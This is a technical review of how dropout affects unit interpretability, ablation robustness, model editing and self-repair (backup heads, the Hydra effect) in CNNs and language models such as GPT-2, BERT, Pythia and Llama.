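3. Compare the marked regions with the regions labelled as a given concept, such as "lamp".

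The score is the intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two sets of regions overlap divided by the total area they cover:

IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|

M is the area the unit marks and L is the labelled area, each summed over the images. A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if its score for that concept is above 0.04. A layer's score is the number of different concepts its units detect.

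The threshold is low enough that a unit can count as a lamp detector even though it misses 90% of the lamp area and 80% of what it marks isn't lamp. This happens if the unit marks 50 pixels, the lamps cover 100 and the overlap is 10, which gives an IoU of 10/140, or about 0.07. Bau and colleagues found that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of networks, so the method is safer for comparing networks than for interpreting a single unit. *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs* (2020) tested AlexNet's units with other measures and found that even the most selective ones missed many examples of their object, responded to many images without it, or both.

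### Single units and random directions

To test whether individual units detect concepts better than random mixtures of units do, Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer. Each new coordinate was a mixture of all the old units. The number of concepts detected fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information.

The rotation didn't make the layer less useful either. In a longer paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), the team retrained AlexNet's fully connected layers on either the original or the rotated features. Scene-recognition accuracy was 51.9% with the original features and 51.7% with the rotated ones.

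Features lined up with individual units in conv5, and dropout on those units can't be the reason, because AlexNet applies dropout only in its fully connected layers. Dropout in those layers could still have affected conv5 indirectly. To test this, Bau and colleagues trained AlexNet without dropout. This version had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors than the standard one, and its accuracy was 49.2% instead of 50.0%.

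The team showed the numbers of detectors only as bars in a chart, so the size of the change is uncertain. MIT CSAIL's results page for a version trained with dropout for longer is titled *102/256 units covering 64 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, which gives a sense of scale.

A unit that responds to a grid texture is as well aligned with a feature as one that responds to lamps. The experiment therefore suggests that dropout changed which features the units represented, not that it was needed for alignment. Three more copies of the standard network, trained from different random starting weights, had similar numbers of detectors, so chance differences between runs seem to be small, though only one network was trained without dropout.

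Some of the difference may come from how well the networks learned the task. *Understanding Locally Competitive Networks* (2014) compares networks trained on handwritten digits with and without dropout. The networks had three layers of 800 ReLU units, and both kinds were trained from the same five sets of starting weights. The researchers recorded which units were active for each image and tested how well this pattern alone identified the digit. When they stopped dropout training once both networks had about the same validation error, the patterns identified the digit about equally well. The dropout network's patterns became better only as training continued and its error fell further.

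Accuracy is a poor guide to interpretability. Bau and colleagues also added batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's activations using their average and spread over a batch of images. Accuracy rose slightly, to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly.

Like the conv5 units, GPT-2's neurons almost certainly never had dropout applied to them directly, although other parts of the network did. If the AlexNet result carries over, removing dropout from a model like GPT-2 might change what its neurons respond to without making them less interpretable overall.

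### Dropout on the units themselves

*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018), a later paper by some of the same researchers, compared a standard AlexNet, which has dropout only in its fully connected layers, to one that also dropped half of the conv5 units at each training step. Dropping a unit removed its whole activation map, not just the values at some positions.

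One study measured how much each unit mattered by zeroing it and checking accuracy separately for each of 365 kinds of scene. Overall accuracy hides most of the effect. In the standard network, zeroing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. For more than half of the conv5 units, zeroing the unit lowered accuracy by over 10% for at least one kind of scene.

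With dropout on conv5, removing any single unit caused a much smaller drop in accuracy on the kind of scene it affected most. There were also far fewer interpretable units, as measured with Network Dissection. Zhou and colleagues concluded that dropout had spread the information about each kind of scene over many units.

Network Dissection found that units trained with dropout matched concepts less well even when none were ablated, as we'd expect if dropout had spread features across units. This matters because smaller drops under ablation could, on their own, mean only that the network had learned to tolerate missing units.

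This is evidence against the idea that dropout aligns features with neurons, and it seems to conflict with the toy autoencoders, where dropout rates of 0.4 and above did align them. The autoencoders' hidden units had no activation function, so there was no existing alignment for dropout to reduce. AlexNet's units have a ReLU and were already aligned with features without dropout. Conv5 also has 256 units, compared with two or five in the smallest autoencoders, so a feature can spread across many more units.

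The new network was 2% less accurate, so some of its units may have been less interpretable because it had learned less. Lower accuracy probably isn't the whole explanation, because zeroing units in conv4, the layer before, did more damage than in the standard network. Zhou and colleagues describe this as compensation. The network seems to have relied more on individual units in a layer that dropout didn't affect.

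### Removing units one after another

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018), Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested how many units a network can lose. They zeroed a growing fraction of its units in random order, measured accuracy at each step, and repeated the process with other random orders. A network that depends heavily on individual units loses accuracy early.

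The dropout experiment used fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, with dropout rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. Some networks learned the correct labels, while others learned randomly shuffled labels, which they could do only by memorising the images. The experiment measured accuracy on the training images because random labels can't be predicted for new images.

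All the networks lost little accuracy until the fraction of zeroed units reached the dropout rate used in training. Beyond that, the networks that had memorised random labels soon began to fail. The networks trained on correct labels were much more robust, and their robustness was about the same at all three dropout rates.

Morcos and colleagues had predicted the sudden failure. If a network protects itself by copying information to several units, training rewards only as many copies as it needs at the trained rate. Suppose a network needs 20 pieces of information to identify an image, each stored in three separate units, and any one of the three is enough. If each unit is missing with probability q, the chance of losing at least one piece is

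1 − (1 − q³)²⁰

This is about 2% when 10% of the units are missing, 15% when 20% are missing and 93% when half are missing. Three copies are plenty for training with a dropout rate of 0.1, but not enough when half the network is removed.

The common claim that dropout protects a network up to the trained rate and no further fits only the networks that memorised random labels. With correct labels, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.3 made little difference to robustness. The comparison included no network trained without dropout, so we can't tell from it how much of the robustness at a rate of 0.1 came from dropout. The paper's other MNIST networks can't serve as that baseline because they trained for 640 epochs, while the dropout networks trained for 5,000.

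Networks can also become robust to ablation for reasons other than dropout. In a separate comparison on small colour photographs, Morcos and colleagues found that convolutional networks with batch normalisation consistently withstood more ablation than those without it. So if a language model does well after losing some neurons, we can't infer that it was trained with dropout.

### Why equal ablation scores can mean different things

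Dropout also complicates comparing ablation results between networks trained with and without it, because it changes how later layers respond to zeros. With neuron dropout at a rate of 0.1, later layers receive a zero from any given unit at least one time in ten during training, whatever the input. This discourages them from depending too much on any one unit, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) adds that they learn to treat a zero as a sign that the component carries no information about the input.

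In a classifier trained without dropout, zeroing a unit can produce a combination of activations that never occurred in training. Suppose one unit normally responds to beds and another to pillows, and the two are almost always active together. If we zero the bed unit on a picture of a bedroom, the later layers receive the pillow activation without the bed activation. This unfamiliar combination may harm the classifier's output more than the loss of information about beds would on its own.

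Zeroing a unit could lower accuracy by five points both in a network trained with neuron dropout and in one trained without it. In the first network, all five points may come from losing the unit's information. In the second, two points may come from the lost information and three from the unfamiliar combination of activations. The ablation scores would be equal even though the first unit's information matters more.

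*Optimal ablation for interpretability* describes zero ablation as more accurate for models trained with dropout, but possibly less useful. Interpretability research tries to identify what each component specialises in, and dropout may reduce specialisation.

Even without dropout in training, later layers of a network often receive zeros from ReLU units, so zeroing a unit doesn't always give them an unusual input. Morcos and colleagues found that zeroing units in their convolutional networks did less damage than setting them to their average values, and they list no dropout in the training details for those networks. A zero may still be unusual when the network's input would normally make that unit active.

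Ablation can be unlike anything in training even for a network trained with dropout. At a dropout rate of 0.1, each training step removes about 205 of a layer's 2,048 units and scales up the rest by a factor of 1.11, but practically never removes half the layer. This is another possible reason, besides running out of copies, why Morcos and colleagues' memorising networks failed beyond their trained dropout rate.

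One partial check is to repeat the experiment with mean ablation. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) did this for language models, ablating the 1% of units most responsive to a grammatical pattern and measuring the loss of accuracy. The losses from zero and mean ablation were correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in most of the models, including Llama and Mistral, but at only 0.541 in GPT-2. In the models with high correlations, average activations were very close to zero, so the two methods did nearly the same thing. GPT-2's averages were often significantly different from zero. A comparison of GPT-2 with Llama that uses only zero ablation could therefore find a difference unrelated to dropout.

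### Differences from language models

The dropout rate in AlexNet was much higher than in most language models. Zhou and colleagues used 0.5 on conv5, the same rate AlexNet normally has in its fully connected layers, while early transformers usually used 0.1. Morcos and colleagues included a rate of 0.1 but had no dropout-free network to compare it with.

The networks also saw their training data many times. Bau and colleagues' AlexNet trained on 300,000 batches of 256 images from a set of 2.4 million, or about 32 epochs. A language model that sees each text about once has less chance to memorise it, so it may be more like the networks trained on correct labels, whose robustness hardly depended on the dropout rate.

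The results for dropout on hidden units apply more directly to T5, which masked its MLP neurons, than to GPT-2 or BERT. The match is imperfect even for T5, because later layers in a transformer can still read earlier layers' outputs from the residual stream. In AlexNet, each layer's output replaces the previous one, so whatever dropout removes from conv5 is lost to all later layers. AlexNet and the MNIST networks have no residual stream, so these experiments can't show what residual dropout does to the stream's coordinates.

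## BERT and Pythia models retrained with and without dropout

To isolate the effects of dropout, Liu and colleagues trained versions of BERT and Pythia that differed only in whether they used it. Training without dropout improved language modelling and performance on three other tasks, and it made one method of editing BERT succeed more often. They hypothesise that dropout leads a model to keep several separate copies of a fact. If so, removing one component from a model trained with dropout could make that component appear to store much less than it does. But the evidence for the copies is indirect, and the experiments probably never dropped individual neurons.

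### The training runs

The team trained BERT on a sample of 10 billion tokens, and Pythia at two sizes, 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They used dropout rates from 0 to 0.3 and made a single pass through the data.

Google originally trained BERT with a dropout rate of 0.1, while EleutherAI trained Pythia without dropout. A Pythia model retrained with a little dropout is therefore about as close as we can get to one trained as GPT-2 probably was.

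Some runs used *early dropout*, which applied dropout for the first 35% of training and then turned it off. The idea is that dropout can make the first updates more consistent across batches, and that turning it off later lets the model use its full capacity.

The new BERT runs made a single pass through their text, while the original made about 40. Dropout can help when text repeats, as it did for T5, so the new runs can't show that Google was wrong to use it.

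The sample was also small compared with the original Pythia's. Each of those models was trained on 299.9 billion tokens, according to EleutherAI's description, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, so BERT's 10 billion is about 3% as many. "Single epoch" is also only approximate for Pythia, since the same description shows that the standard models trained for just under one epoch and those using deduplicated data for about one and a half.

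### "MLP dropout" probably didn't mask neurons

"MLP dropout" could mean a mask on an MLP layer's hidden units or on its output. In Hugging Face's implementations of BERT and Pythia, it can only mean a mask on the output.

Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.modeling_bert* splits the MLP layer into two parts. The first expands the vector and applies the activation function, without dropout. The second projects the result back down, applies dropout, adds the residual stream and normalises the sum. Dropout therefore doesn't mask the neurons' activations before they reach the output projection.

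Pythia uses the same architecture as GPT-NeoX. Hugging Face's *GPT-NeoX* says that the `hidden_dropout` setting applies dropout to the word embeddings, the states after attention and the states after the MLP. A modified copy of the code, Hugging Face's *PonderingPythia-1.4B / modeling_gpt_neox.py*, matches this description. Its MLP consists of an expansion, an activation function and a projection, with dropout applied only to the projection's output.

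| Activations | BERT | Pythia |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Masked after normalisation | Masked |
| Attention probabilities | Masked | Masked |
| Attention layer's output | Masked before addition and normalisation | Masked before addition |
| MLP hidden units | Not masked | Not masked |
| MLP layer's output | Masked before addition and normalisation | Masked before addition |

Liu and colleagues don't state which version of the code they used, and they could have modified it. If they used the standard code, they tested the kind of dropout that GPT-2 probably had, not the kind in T5.

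The masks also affect the two models' neurons in slightly different ways. In BERT, an MLP layer reads the stream after the attention layer before it has added its output, so its input includes the noise from that layer's mask. Pythia's attention and MLP layers normally work in parallel:

x → x + D₁ attn(x) + D₂ mlp(x)

D₁ and D₂ are separate dropout masks, and the formula omits the normalisation before each layer. The attention and MLP layers in a block take the same input x, so noise from the attention layer doesn't reach the MLP layer in that block, but noise from every earlier block does.

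Anyone repeating the experiment has to set the dropout rates explicitly, because a script that relied on the defaults would train BERT with dropout and Pythia without it. The defaults are zero for GPT-NeoX, the architecture Pythia uses, but Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* gives 0.1 for both of BERT's dropout settings.

### Better performance without dropout

Liu and colleagues found that models pretrained without dropout did better at language modelling and on the tests SQuAD (question answering), MNLI (sentence pairs) and BLiMP (grammar). BLiMP contains pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats near the door sleep" and "The cats near the door sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

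The tests on finished models matter because training loss can be misleading. Dropout removes some of a model's activations during each training prediction, which raises the loss even if the model has learned as much as one trained without it. Dropout is off during the BLiMP test, so a lower score there means that the model learned less about grammar, or learned it in a form that works less well without dropout.

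SQuAD and MNLI scores depend on fine-tuning as well as pretraining. The team used dropout when fine-tuning on SQuAD, so even the "no dropout" model was trained with some at that stage. If anything, this should have favoured the models already adapted to dropout, but pretraining without it still gave better results.

Early dropout was also worse than no dropout. As the earlier one-weight example showed, a model trained with dropout can learn weights that suit the noise and are slightly wrong once the noise stops. A model trained with early dropout has the remaining 65% of training to correct this, but it still did worse, so this mismatch probably isn't the only reason dropout hurts performance. The model may have learned less during the first 35% of training, or settled into a solution that later training didn't fully undo.

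The improvement from removing dropout also complicates interpretability research. A model that predicts text better than another may have learned more facts or assign them higher probability. Any difference in how the two models store facts could then come from dropout's effect on what they learned, rather than from a direct effect on storage.

### Two ways to edit BERT

Model editing is an attempt to change one thing a model has learned, such as its answer to a particular question, without retraining it. Liu and colleagues compared two methods on BERT.

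The first, MEND, changes the model's weights. It starts from the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change each weight to make the new answer more likely. For a matrix W that receives the vector x at one token, the gradient has a simple form:

G = δxᵀ

δ is the gradient with respect to the matrix's output. In BERT-base, the matrix that brings an MLP layer's 3,072 neurons back to 768 coordinates has about 2.4 million weights, but δ and x together contain only 3,840 numbers. MEND trains a small network to turn these two vectors into better ones, δ̃ and x̃, and then makes the change

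W → W − α δ̃x̃ᵀ

where α is a learned step size. The small network learns from many example edits, with a penalty for changing the model's output on unrelated text.

The second method, ReFT, leaves the weights alone and changes the representation as it passes through the model. In its standard form, it replaces the vector h at chosen layers and tokens with

h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

Here W is a small learned matrix, b is a learned offset, and R picks out a few directions at right angles to one another. ReFT replaces the current values along those directions with new ones calculated from h. If R picks out only the first coordinate and the new value is 3, the vector (2, 5) becomes (3, 5).

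After enough training, MEND succeeded more often on BERT models trained without dropout, while ReFT showed no significant difference. The team took the MEND result to suggest that dropout produces several separate copies of a fact that a single edit can't easily change together.

### Copies don't always make gradient editing harder

A gradient reaches every weight that contributes to the answer. If a model stores "The capital of France is Paris" in four places, a gradient update therefore acts on all four. The explanation assumes that an edit changes only one copy, so that the other three still make "Paris" more likely.

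Suppose the score for the old answer is the sum of four weights, each equal to 1. The gradient is the same for all four, so a step that reduces each weight by 0.5 lowers the score from 4 to 2. If the whole fact is stored in a single weight of 4, the same step lowers the score only to 3.5, so copies make the edit easier in this example.

The copies could still make editing harder. An editor such as MEND usually changes only some of the model's matrices, so it may not be able to change every copy. If it can change only one of the four weights and has to bring the score down to −1, it must move that weight from 1 to −4. A change that large is more likely to damage the model's other answers, which MEND is trained to avoid.

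Alternatively, some copies may be backups, which affect the output only when the main copy is missing. Suppose the score is the larger of two values, 2 and 1.9. The gradient is nonzero only for the 2, because a small change to the 1.9 doesn't affect the score. But setting the 2 to zero lowers the score by only 0.1, to 1.9.

The hypothesis therefore holds only if there are copies in layers MEND doesn't edit, or copies that act as backups. We can't tell from the MEND success rate alone whether BERT has either kind.

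The ReFT result doesn't show whether several early layers write copies of a fact into the residual stream. We'd expect no difference if there were no copies, but we'd also expect little difference if there were, because ReFT can correct their combined effect at a later layer. The lack of statistical significance also doesn't show that the two kinds of model are equally easy to edit, since a test with few edits or noisy scores can miss a real difference.

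### Would these masks reward copies?

Residual dropout favours writing the same fact from more than one layer, because each layer's output has its own mask. But this effect is weak if the model can spread the fact over many coordinates instead.

By the squared-error calculation for the toy autoencoders, a fact of strength 1 stored in a single coordinate is read with a typical error of about 0.33 at a dropout rate of 0.1. Spreading the fact evenly over 768 coordinates, the width of BERT-base, cuts that error to about 0.012. Writing half of it from each of two layers reduces the error only a little further, to about 0.0085, and takes up neurons in another layer that could have stored something else.

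This calculation leaves out normalisation and everything else in the residual stream, so it doesn't rule out copies, but it means we can't assume they exist just because BERT was trained with dropout.

Attention dropout gives a stronger reason for another kind of duplication, in which two heads retrieve the same information, because it rarely removes both heads' connections to that information at once. At a dropout rate of 0.1, it removes both 1% of the time, and at 0.3, 9%.

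The two heads would both carry the same stored fact, though, rather than each storing a copy. If an MLP layer stores the fact at the token "France" and two heads carry it to the end of the sentence, editing the MLP layer changes what both heads carry. This sort of redundancy would make a head look less important under ablation, but it needn't stop MEND from working.

### Other explanations for the editing result

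Models trained without dropout also performed better, which alone may make them easier to edit. MEND has to learn how gradients relate to facts, and this may be easier in a model that represents the facts more clearly. The editing advantage appeared only after enough training, which fits this explanation and the copies hypothesis equally well, because a model has to learn a fact before it can store one or several copies of it.

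Dropout could also make a model harder to edit even if it doesn't create any copies. It trains the model to give much the same output when its internal values vary. An edit to the weights works by changing those values, so a model that is less sensitive to such changes may need a larger edit. MEND can learn to make larger edits, but these may also affect unrelated answers.

Even a clear difference in editing success would be at best indirect evidence of where a model stores its facts, because an editor can override a fact somewhere other than where the model stores it. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared the layers where causal tests located a fact with the layers where editing worked best. The tests gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit.

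### Gaps in the description of BERT

The paper names both BERT-base and BERT-large, which is about three times as large. The default configuration in Hugging Face's documentation has 12 layers and a width of 768, so a script that didn't specify a size would have trained BERT-base. BERT-base is therefore a reasonable guess for the model that was retrained, but it is only a guess.

The numbers of training steps, batch sizes and token counts in the paper don't obviously agree with one another either. This matters because the number of tokens a model processes is

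steps × sequences per batch × tokens per sequence

For example, with batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens each, one pass through 10 billion tokens takes about 76,000 steps, and twice as many steps would mean two passes. A second pass probably wouldn't reverse the results, since repeating the data a few times does little harm, but it would make the comparison less clearly about single-epoch training.

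The performance results agree across BERT and two sizes of Pythia, and with the earlier results for T5 and Thomas's small GPT-2-style model, so they don't depend heavily on these details. The copies hypothesis has weaker support because its evidence comes only from BERT. BERT fills in missing words using text on both sides and normalises the stream after each layer, while GPT-2, Pythia and Llama do neither.

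### How to look for the copies directly

Liu and colleagues chose not to run activation or causal probes, which examine or change a model's internal values to find where it stores a piece of information. They released their trained models, so others can run these probes without repeating the pretraining.

One test would take facts that a dropout model and a dropout-free model predict with about the same confidence, then ablate the components involved in each fact one after another, starting with the one that has the largest effect. If the dropout model has three full copies of a fact and the other model has one, the first removal should seriously impair the prediction only in the dropout-free model. The dropout model should still predict the fact until the third removal. If the facts are just harder to shift in the dropout model, the test should not find several components that can each supply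 the answer without the others.

Comparing the models on facts they predict with similar confidence would reduce the problem that one model is better than the other. Researchers could also compare the dropout model with an earlier checkpoint of the dropout-free model that has the same loss, if one is available. They could use the same pairs of Pythia models to test whether residual dropout changes the kurtosis of the residual stream or what single neurons respond to, since editing scores don't measure either.

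## Backup heads in GPT-2 and self-repair in Chinchilla, Pythia and Llama

Liu and colleagues could only infer extra copies of a fact in BERT from how hard the model was to edit. In GPT-2, researchers have observed backups directly. When they removed the attention heads that normally supply a name, other heads supplied it instead. They suggested that dropout was the cause. Researchers have since found similar repair in Chinchilla-type and Pythia models trained without dropout, so dropout isn't necessary for it. Dropout may still strengthen it, but nobody seems to have measured self-repair in two language models that differ only in dropout.

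### How GPT-2 replaces a missing name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how the smallest GPT-2 completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. They scored the model by its *logit difference*, the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Across 100,000 sentences the difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

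Three heads late in the model do most of the copying. These *name mover heads* attend to "Mary" and write that name into the residual stream, which raises its logit. To check for similar heads they had missed, Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once using mean ablation. They replaced each head's output with its average over sentences that had the same structure but three unrelated names, which preserved information about the grammar but removed information about who was who. The logit difference fell by only 5%.

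After the knockout, other heads wrote the name. The team called the eight with the largest direct effect *backup name mover heads*. Before the knockout, only four of these behaved much like name movers. Two copied both names equally, and the other two mostly copied the wrong name.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the handover again. Removing the three name movers lowered the logit difference from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. To test whether this rise mattered, they held the backup heads at their original outputs while the name movers were missing, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

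Wang and colleagues hypothesised that the backup heads came from "the use of dropout during training", which they thought had made the model robust to failing parts, and they called for more work on the question. The guess was reasonable, but GPT-2's dropout almost certainly never removed whole heads. Attention dropout could cut a head's connection to "Mary" at one position, but this disturbs the model less than the knockout does. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-2 without dropout, in which case the hypothesis is wrong.

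### The Hydra effect

In *The Hydra Effect*, a DeepMind team looked for the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla-type model. DeepMind had trained it without dropout or any other method that deliberately removes parts of the network, such as stochastic depth or layer dropout, which skip whole layers at random.

The team used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as the sport that Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they removed one layer at a time by resample ablation, using its outputs on 15 other prompts as replacements. They then added up the changes in the direct effects of all later attention and MLP layers on the model's top answer:

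compensation = Σ (DEₗ after ablation − DEₗ before ablation)

DEₗ is the direct effect of layer l. Suppose an attention layer adds 2 to the logit of "baseball". When that layer is removed, a later attention layer adds 1.3 instead of 0.5, and a later MLP layer subtracts 0.4 instead of 1. The compensation is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the logit falls by about 0.6 instead of 2.

Both kinds of change occurred in the real model. When the team removed attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 contributed more. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP layers normally lower the logit of the top answer, which the team called *erasure*. These layers lowered it less when the team removed the attention layer promoting that answer.

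At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Compensation tracked a layer's direct effect most closely at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit explained 92% of the variance. That figure measures the fit, not the share of the lost logit restored. Nearly all of the response at layer 23 came from MLP layers lowering the logit less. Other attention layers contributed more when the team ablated earlier layers, and this is the behaviour most like GPT-2's backup heads.

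### Repairing the loss of a single head

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and the loss of one head might have a different effect. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda removed heads one at a time from GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models, using general text instead of prompts written for one task. They defined

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE_head

where Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's logit and ΔDE_head is the change in the head's own direct effect. Take a head with a direct effect of 0.5. Resample ablation gives it an output from unrelated text, so its direct effect falls to about 0, and ΔDE_head is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The rest of the model has made up 60% of the loss.

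Rushing and Nanda found repair in the later layers of all three families, so it isn't limited to GPT-2 or to narrow tasks. It was usually incomplete, and it varied widely from token to token, even for the same head. For one head in Pythia-410M with a large direct effect, the size of that effect on a token didn't predict how much removing the head would hurt the model's performance. On some tokens, the repair was larger than the loss, so the model did better without the head.

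### Rescaling and erasure

Part of this repair requires no response from any head or neuron. Before it computes the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to the stream's length. A head that promotes the right answer often writes in much the same direction as other components, so removing it tends to shorten the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, which enlarges everything that remains. If nothing else changes,

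Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE_head

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling therefore repairs 0.29 of the lost 0.5, almost as much as in the earlier example.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling by layer normalisation (LayerNorm) offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat the figure as rough because the percentages for individual tokens were often extreme and they had to cap them at 0 and 100. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which would usually be a smaller amount. Llama's version of layer normalisation can repair losses in the same way.

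Rescaling also explains how zeroing a head in Pythia-160M could improve the model's prediction even though the head's direct effect was positive. The head was in the last attention layer, so the final normalisation was the only later component its removal could affect.

A few neurons account for much of the remaining self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later neuron that responds to the head subtracts 0.7. Without the head, the neuron no longer subtracts anything, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1. Rushing and Nanda call this *anti-erasure*. They measured it on the tokens where one late head in Llama-7B had its largest direct effects. On more than 40% of these tokens, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the final MLP layer offset at least 10% of the head's direct effect.

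The neurons responsible for self-repair vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens tested. Many other neurons also changed slightly after an ablation, and much of this change cancelled out, so a handful of neurons doesn't fully explain self-repair.

### The name task without dropout

These experiments leave a gap, because the DeepMind team removed whole layers and tested facts, while Rushing and Nanda averaged over all kinds of text. A closer comparison with GPT-2's backup heads comes from Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, who gave six Pythia models the same name task. In each model, they switched off or weakened enough of the heads that retrieve the name to remove a direct contribution of about 0.8 logits. They then measured how much of the loss reached the output:

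| Pythia model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in logit difference | Share repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% |

A negative fall means the logit difference rose. EleutherAI trained all six models without dropout, yet the three smallest compensated for the entire loss on the task that had first led researchers to suspect dropout as a cause. In the 1B model, one head supplied at least 90% of the positive response from other heads. When the team held fixed the outputs of that head and of two heads that suppress the answer, the whole loss reached the model's output. These results are better evidence than Chinchilla's that backup heads like GPT-2's can develop without dropout.

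Gupta and colleagues also tested OPT, which Meta trained with a dropout rate of 0.1. They damaged the name-retrieving heads by storing their weights in 4 bits. The share of the direct loss that reached the output rose from 55% in Pythia-410M to 91% in Pythia-12B, and from 41% in OPT-125M to 98% in OPT-6.7B. OPT-6.7B therefore showed less repair than Pythia-12B in this test, whereas we might expect large OPT models to show more if dropout were the main source of repair.

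That is weak evidence about dropout, because the two families also differ in design and data, and OPT-6.7B still showed substantial repair when the team removed heads outright. The more reliable finding is that repair can vary a lot with model size at the same dropout rate.

### Dropout could still add to self-repair

The DeepMind team wrote in *The Hydra Effect* that they had disproved Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, but what they disproved was a general version of it, in which self-repair develops only in models trained with dropout. Wang and colleagues could still be right about GPT-2, since two models can develop the same behaviour for different reasons. For example, a model without dropout might repair 50% of the effect of removing a typical head, while an otherwise identical model with dropout repairs 70%. Dropout would then explain some of GPT-2's self-repair, even though Chinchilla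 developed self-repair without it.

Harsher kinds of dropout do make models more robust to losing components. *Scheduled DropHead* (2020) reports that removing the dominant attention head did significantly less damage to translation models trained with random removal of whole heads than to those trained without it. *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout* (2019) reports that dropping more layers in training helps a model perform better when many layers are removed afterwards. In image classifiers, too, dropping a layer's units in training made the loss of any one unit less harmful.

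In all these cases, training removed the same kind of component that the researchers later removed. GPT-2's dropout didn't remove heads or neurons, so we can't assume it had the same effect.

Weak evidence also suggests that dropout might reduce one form of self-repair. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that many layers in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 partly reverse what the previous layer wrote. The outputs of these neighbouring layers typically had a cosine similarity between −0.15 and −0.3, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exactly opposite ones. The size of the correction depends on how much the previous layer wrote, so ablating one layer should also remove the next layer's correction, which would count as self-repair.

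GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this pattern, and Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout on layer outputs may be the reason. This is plausible because dropout masks each layer's output independently. Suppose one layer writes 1 to a coordinate and the next removes half of the value there. At a dropout rate of 0.1, the result has a variance of about 0.059, compared with 0.028 if the first layer had written 0.5 directly, so dropout would discourage a model from writing something and then partly erasing it.

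But the seven model families differ in many other ways. The evidence about Phi is that its architecture includes dropout blocks, but Pythia's does too, with the rate set to zero. Training length could also matter, since the pattern began to appear in OLMo 7B only after about half a trillion tokens.

Researchers could test this properly with the Pythia models that Liu and colleagues retrained with and without dropout, by removing heads with similar direct effects from both versions and comparing the self-repair. They could also check whether neighbouring layers oppose each other only in the version without dropout. Several training runs at each dropout rate would be better than one, because self-repair is noisy.

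### Other explanations for self-repair

LayerNorm rescaling and anti-erasure describe what happens when a component is removed. They don't show why training produces a model that responds this way, which the dropout hypothesis was meant to explain.

As an alternative, the DeepMind team suggests that training may occasionally break a component by accident, which would favour networks that can cope with failures even without dropout. The team calls this "natural dropout" and says it is conjecture. Nobody seems to have tested it since. A test would have to find such breakages during training and check whether self-repair increased after them.

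Rushing and Nanda discuss another possibility, *iterative inference*, in which each layer improves a draft answer in the residual stream. Several heads may then be able to make the same improvement. Once one head has made it, the residual stream no longer contains the signal that the later heads respond to. If we remove the first head, the signal remains and a later head makes the improvement instead.

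There is some evidence for this in GPT-2. The backup heads sometimes move names on other text without any ablation, and they also do so when researchers give them the residual stream that the name movers normally read. In GPT-2 Medium, adding one head's output, multiplied by three, to that head's input reduced the head's direct effect, as we'd expect if the output signals that the task is already done.

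Other evidence fits less well. Rushing and Nanda have the impression that self-repair doesn't occur for induction heads, which continue patterns from earlier in the text. The name task also depends on heads that prepare information for later heads, rather than making interchangeable attempts at the same answer.

In 2023, Callum McDougall and colleagues described a more specific mechanism in GPT-2, called *copy suppression*. Some heads detect a word that the model is about to predict and lower its logit. Without the name movers, these heads have less to suppress. When Gupta and colleagues removed the ten strongest name-retrieving heads from GPT-2 XL, the model made up 0.97 logits of the resulting drop. Weaker suppression supplied 0.32 of this, other heads and MLP layers 0.51, and normalisation 0.14. In Pythia, weaker suppression accounted for about two-thirds of the repair at 410M but none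 of it at 1B, so it can't explain self-repair in general.

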